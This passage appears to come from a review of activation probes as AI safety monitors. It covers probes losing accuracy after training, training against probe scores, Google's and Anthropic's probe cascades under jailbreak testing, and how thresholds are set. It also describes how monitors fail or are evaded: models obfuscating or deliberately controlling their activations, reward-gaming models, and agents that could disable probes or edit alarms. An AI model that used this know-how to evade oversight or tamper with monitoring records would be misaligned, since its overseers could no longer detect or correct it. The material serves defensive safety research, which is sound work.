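A new probe can fail even when the model's activations still contain the information it is meant to detect, which complicates the usual advice to train one and see whether it works. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 system prompts and trained a new probe for each, using only conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The low scores didn't mean the information was lost, because a single probe trained under another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the old one 0.986 on the same conversations, although both were perfect on conversations with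 allies. A new probe is a good test for lost information only if its training data separate the property of interest from everything that usually accompanies it.

Jayabahu did not retest the models of Taufeeque and colleagues, so this explanation of their result is only a possibility. The probes trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples. Because the prompt states the secret bit, the probes may have read a leftover copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had computed.

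To address that last problem, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. But attempts to teach a model this version of the game by reinforcement learning failed. Training a probe on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

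Reinforcement learning may also cause some real loss of information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a probe through training that rewarded a model for writing working code. The probe read which task the prompt had assigned to which name, which is unrelated to deception. An unchanged probe fell from 86.4% accuracy to 71.4%, while new probes trained at each stage fell to 79.2%, avoiding about half of the drop. The researchers caution that the other half may not reflect lost information, because the information may have become harder for a linear probe to read.

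### Using a probe's score to train the model

Some developers use probes to train models as well as to monitor them. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, proposes rewarding a model when a probe indicates that its claims are correct. This training may teach the model to obfuscate its activations instead of behaving better. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

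How the score enters the training makes a large difference. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes a response $y$, and $s_\theta(y)$ the probe's score for it. The average score changes with the model's parameters in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(y)\big].$$

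The left-hand term lowers the score by training the model to write fewer responses that the probe scores highly, while the right-hand term changes the model's activations so that the same text gets a lower score. A developer can leave out the right-hand term by treating the score as a fixed number.

Fel and colleagues tested this in models that had learned to game their reward. With the right-hand term included, the models stopped cheating. The original probe became much less accurate, but a new linear probe worked. Without that term, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

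*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports an earlier, similar comparison of two ways to train Gemma 3 1B to reply less toxically to toxic comments. In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each comment and learned to prefer the reply a probe ranked least toxic over the one it ranked most toxic. Because the probe only ranked the replies, nothing rewarded the model for changing the activations of a given text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict toxic comments, with a penalty equal to the probe's estimate of toxicity, which acted directly on the activations.

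The researchers then measured the AUROC of the probes they had trained against, of held-out probes they had kept aside, and of new probes trained afterwards:

| Method | Signal | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference training | One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
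| Preference training | Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic replies 22% to 23% of the time. Preference training reduced this substantially and left the probes accurate. Toxicity increased under supervised fine-tuning, and a probe-based penalty only slightly limited the increase. The penalty also made the probe it used a little less accurate, but a new probe scored 0.973. This fits better with the old probe misreading the retrained model's activations than with the model losing the information about toxicity.

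Oddly, probe performance fell most when a text classifier did the ranking and no probe was involved. Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking by a probe helps preserve the features that the probe reads. Chance may also explain some of the result, because they ran each method once and describe the results as noisy. In the same test, new probes did worse than held-out ones (0.770 against 0.866). Loss of information alone cannot explain that gap, because a new probe could in principle have learned the same weights as a held-out one.

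*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested a different remedy, updating the probe as the model trains. With frozen probes, harmful behaviour persisted but the probes stopped flagging it. With updated probes, harmfulness fell sharply in two models, and a third model's score on an honesty test rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New linear probes then detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before training.

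This is good evidence that training against a probe doesn't necessarily remove the information the probe uses. But those AUROCs were measured on a fixed set of labelled examples, and classifying those is easier than catching whatever harmful answers the retrained model still gives. As a side effect of the training, the models rarely refused harmful requests outright and often misread them as innocent or produced broken text.

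A probe's reliability also depends on its design. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes became unreliable as the model's answers grew longer during training. A design from Kramár and colleagues, which learns how much weight to give each token, held up better.

### Training a model to stay readable

Instead of repairing the monitor after each change, a developer can train the model to keep certain information easy to read. Dingeto's method adds small linear classifiers that predict chosen content from the activations, and trains them together with the model:

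$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{text}}(\theta) + w\,L_{\text{read}}(\theta, \phi).$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $\phi$ are the classifiers' parameters, and $L_{\text{read}}$ grows when the classifiers predict the chosen content badly. The weight $w$ sets how much readability counts.

In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the chosen content was whether each of 64 words appeared in the text. New probes, which had played no part in the training, detected this with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the method. Any harm to text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. Independent probes were essential for checking the result, because in a version with 512 words, the built-in classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes could not detect which words appeared. Giving the rare words more weight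 fixed this.

Dingeto's method makes information readable on ordinary inputs. Obfuscated adversarial training, proposed by Bailey and colleagues, is meant to keep it readable under attack. The developer trains a probe for harmfulness, freezes it, and then trains the model on attacks against that probe so that harmful content still scores high. The model therefore adapts to the probe, which reverses the usual arrangement. This method aims to make harmful answers detectable, whereas latent adversarial training and circuit breakers aim to prevent them.

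One researcher's case study from September 2026 examined two Llama 3.2 models trained in this way, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The training had used LoRA adapters, and each adapter's matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts:

$$BA = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

For an input $x$ to the adapter, each part adds the direction $u_i$ to the output with strength $\sigma_i v_i^{\top}x$. In the adapters that write to the model's main stream of activations, the leading direction $u_1$ aligned closely with the probe, with a cosine of 0.59 to 0.66 in the smaller model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the larger one, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in spaces of that size. Removing the adapters' component along the probe lowered the probe's scores, so that component helped the monitor.

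Strong attacks still suppressed the signal, and the probes missed harmful answers. An adapter that points in the right direction can produce a weak signal, because the signal's strength, $\sigma_1 v_1^{\top}x$, depends on the input.

The study had only one trained model of each size and no comparison model trained without the method, so it doesn't show that the method caused the alignment or that other models would behave the same way. It also measured the signal only with the frozen probes. New probes trained on the attacked activations could show whether the attacks had removed the information about harm or only moved it where the frozen probes couldn't detect it.

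## How far activation monitors can be relied on for advanced models

Google and Anthropic both run activation probes on models they have also trained to refuse harmful requests. For them, the main question in the dispute about robust training is whether a probe catches the attacks that get past the model's refusals. Neither company's paper compares a probe's performance on more and less robust versions of the same model, but both report how their monitors perform under attack.

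### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes reuse activations that Gemini computes anyway, whereas a language model used as a monitor has to process the whole prompt again. This can double the compute if the monitor is as capable as the model it checks.

Probes trained on short prompts failed on very long ones. The long test prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories and could reach about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in these prompts, compared with 14% in short ones.

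A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss harmful text in a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0, it catches the harmful text in a prompt of 400 tokens, where the average is +0.5, but misses it in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where the average is −0.999. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% of long attacks.

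Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average solves this problem but causes false alarms on long prompts. One such probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

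The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It averages over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result:

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its learned weight. A single odd token has less effect than under a plain maximum, and a harmful passage stands out however long the rest of the prompt is. The table compares this design with others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor:

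| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, automated red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
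| Selected design | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected design needs only short training prompts, which matters if a developer has to train a new probe after every change to the model.

In the last two columns, the selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but twice as many attacks from automated red teaming, in which a language model writes the attacks. The attacking model got no feedback from the probe in the final version of this test, so the probe's 42.5% miss rate may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which fits the view that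 an attack's success depends mainly on what the attacker knows about the monitor.

A false alarm rate of 0.7% would produce 7,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, so the researchers also tested a cascade, in which the probe decides clear cases alone and passes uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, but the error margins were wide, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

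### Probes in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5, aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads every exchange while Claude is writing its answer. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this purpose. The final score combines the two:

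$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations begin with the same harmless passage and only one of them later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for the shared passage. Anthropic's researchers avoided this by weighting each position $t$ in the training loss by

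$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. A harmless opening has low scores and so barely counts, while a confident false alarm counts heavily. The probe reads all of the model's layers, because versions that read fewer layers missed more attacks.

The researchers paid testers to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one jailbreak got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give:

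| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One large classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

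The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the system with the probe, and none of them found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. This is good evidence that the probe made the system much cheaper without an obvious loss of robustness. It is weaker evidence that the probe made the system more robust, because the counts are small and the systems protected different versions of Claude. At the vulnerability rate of the system in the third row, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. Experts outside the test programme found jailbreaks that worked on all the questions for the system in the third row, so paid testers finding none doesn't rule them out.

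Anthropic's testers attacked the model and its monitors together, so their results include the effect of Claude's own refusals. Testing them together is the right way to evaluate the whole system, but it can't show how many attacks the probe would have caught on its own.

### Failures that need no attacker

Ordinary spelling mistakes can cause errors in some probes. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a single mistyped letter rotates a language model's activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, although the model usually still understands the request. The effect is local, with less than 15% of it remaining ten tokens later.

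A probe that reads only the last token of a message is therefore vulnerable to mistakes near the end. On Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 3.3 changed characters lowered such a probe's recall at 1% false positives from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who checked AUROC alone would hardly have noticed. The table gives the loss of recall for several designs, in percentage points:

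| What the probe reads | A few errors, mostly near the end | Errors throughout the message |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, equal weights | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, highest scores | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A more complex classifier that read the same last token also lost 12.5 points, so the problem was the probe's reading position rather than its classification method. Adding spelling mistakes to the training data raised recall on the misspelled messages to 93.8%. Recall was higher, at 98.7%, when a fixed text of about 30 tokens was appended to each message and the probe read the activations at the end of that text, away from the mistakes. The added text was discarded before the model answered.

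Unfamiliar data lowered the probes' performance more than misspellings did. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets they had left out of training, AUROC was only 0.81 to 0.92, even with correct spelling.

Rounding errors are a much smaller problem. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order may depend on how many requests a computer processes at once. A probe may therefore read slightly different activations in use than in training. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three language models and tested them under different batch sizes and number formats. At the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

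Verdicts changed more often while the model was generating text, but mostly because the text had changed. With one common 16-bit format, two runs with different batch sizes had different tokens by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. The probe's verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the runs' tokens had diverged, and in at most 0.15% where they matched. These probes classified film reviews and spam rather than attacks, but the lesson probably applies to attack monitors too. An operator who wants to recheck an alarm should save the model's exact output, because generating the answer again may produce different text. Khatri also advises reporting how many individual verdicts change, since changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in overall accuracy.

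### From scores to alarms

An operator has to choose an alarm threshold, and one that works in testing may not work in use. Gao set thresholds for monitors of language-model agents so that no more than 10% of safe cases should cause an alarm. On new tasks in one benchmark, 19% to 20% of safe cases caused one. An excess this large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, so the new tasks must have differed from those used to set the threshold.

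Setting a strict threshold also takes more data than some tests provide. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest score among $m$ independent safe cases. The chance that more than a share $\alpha$ of future safe cases will exceed it is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$, as long as they are of the same kind. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the operator needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

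With $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 29 safe cases for a false alarm rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Gao set no threshold for one benchmark because it had only 23 safe cases. Several attempts at the same task do not count as separate cases, because their scores are likely to be similar.

Training a monitor for the threshold the operator will use may help more than improving its AUROC. Gao retrained one monitor to separate cases well at false positive rates up to 10%, ignoring higher rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at the 5% setting, where recall fell from 72% to 57%.

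### How much the model's own computation adds

As Gao points out, a model's activations can't contain information that wasn't in anything the model read. They can only reduce the work a monitor has to do to interpret what the model read.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much a monitor gains from the activations that actually produced an answer. In their main test, a model judged who was in the wrong in a personal dispute after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers trained one monitor on the original activations and others on activations from the same model reading an altered version of the conversation. The AUROCs were:

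| What the monitor used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Activations for a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Activations for the same text, reformatted | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Activations for the same text, with an added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

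The original activations were best for all four models, but they beat the best alternative by no more than 0.014. Their advantage was often larger in cases where a paraphrase would have changed the correct label. The monitor based on the model's confidence did much worse in those cases, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than in the other cases.

Because the difference is small, an operator should lose little accuracy by running a saved conversation through the model again to review it later. The result also gives some support for using an ordinary model to detect attacks that robust training may have hidden in the main model. But Oldfield and colleagues did not test this, because they always used the same model to process the altered conversations. Their models also gave one-token answers without written reasoning, and the original activations might matter more in longer tasks.

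### Outside users and the monitored model

Monitors face two possible adversaries with different kinds of access. An outside user can only send prompts and see the replies, not the activations or the probe's score. A blocked reply does show the user that the attempt triggered some safeguard. Each attempt takes time or money, and the operator can close the account.

These limits help only if the developer has put good safeguards in place. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four developers in July 2026. For two of the models, they found many jailbreaks that worked across most questions in a risk area. They found none for the other two, and the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. They recommend several layers of safeguards that read text or activations. They tested whole systems, so their results don't show how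 much of the difference between models comes from activation monitors.

The monitored model is a different kind of adversary because it produces the activations that the monitor reads. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested can control their own activations to some extent when told to. In simple tasks, this can be enough to evade monitors, though not reliably. The paper recommends that developers and evaluators track this ability in future models. These results mean that a developer can't assume a model has no influence over its activations, although following an explicit instruction is very different from deciding to hide something.

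The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The abstract of the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. Both reports focus on monitors that read a model's actions and written reasoning, not its activations.

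Activation monitors could become more important as models get better at reasoning without writing down any steps. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A text-only monitor can't detect this reasoning, but the reasoning has to take place in the activations. A probe could detect it there only if somebody knew what to look for and had labelled examples.

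There is also evidence that text monitors still work. Rein (2026), writing for the evaluation organization METR in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in written reasoning and logs. But Rein warns that this evidence helps only if the system can't interfere with the records, and recommends protecting the tools that store and display them as critical security infrastructure. The same should apply to an activation monitor, because an agent that could switch off the probe or edit its alarms would not need to change its activations to avoid detection.

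### Consequences for developers and operators

Developers should refit and retest their monitors after robust training. Refitting is needed because Duan found that even ordinary fine-tuning can make a probe misread a model's activations. Refitting alone isn't enough, because Bailey and colleagues found that probes often missed the attacks that still worked on robustly trained models. The retest should therefore use attacks that succeed against the retrained model, along with enough new safe cases to reset the threshold.

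Refitting and retesting a monitor after every model update takes time, mostly for the retest. A probe that needs only short training prompts is quick to refit, but Anthropic's human testing took about 1,700 hours for one system. A reasonable compromise is to refit the probe and check its threshold after every update, and to repeat the human testing when a change affects how the model handles harmful requests.

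Developers should publish the share of attacks that succeed undetected as well as the detection rate. The Google and Anthropic papers show why both are necessary. Kramár and colleagues report the share of harmful prompts each probe missed, but Gemini would presumably have refused some of those prompts anyway. Anthropic's count of vulnerabilities takes refusals into account, but readers can't tell from it whether the probe is getting worse while the model's refusals improve. Counting undetected successes takes more work because somebody has to judge whether each answer was harmful. Anthropic had language models grade the answers against lists of expected details, which makes this practical for large tests.

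It is also worth keeping some monitors out of training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* and Dingeto's study both needed independent probes to check whether the information was readable. Withholding probes may waste a useful training signal, since the first study found that training against regularly updated probes made two models much less harmful, but a developer can train against some probes and reserve others for checking.

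The reserved probes should differ in their training data, layer or design, because similar probes tend to make similar mistakes. The developer also shouldn't keep discarding versions of the model until one passes the reserved probes. That would amount to training against the probes, although with much weaker pressure than training directly on their scores.

Combining monitors helps to the extent that they miss different attacks. If two monitors each miss a share $p$ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is $r$, both miss

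$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

If each monitor misses 20% of attacks ($p = 0.2$), both miss the same attack 4% of the time if their misses are independent, 12% if the correlation is 0.5 and 20% if they always miss the same attacks. A probe and an external classifier make a good pair because their mistakes overlapped relatively little in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Raising an alarm whenever either monitor fires would also add up their false alarms, which is a reason to combine their scores instead, as Anthropic does.

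A cascade gives up part of this benefit to save money. Anthropic's probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, so attacks that score below the probe's threshold never reach that classifier. Sending everything to a large classifier would close this gap, but in Anthropic's tests such a system cost about 40 times as much. A cheaper option is to also send the larger classifier a random 1% of the traffic the probe has cleared, which would increase its workload by about 17%. This would stop only a few of the missed attacks, but the operator could use the sample to estimate how many the probe is missing and lower the threshold if there are too many.
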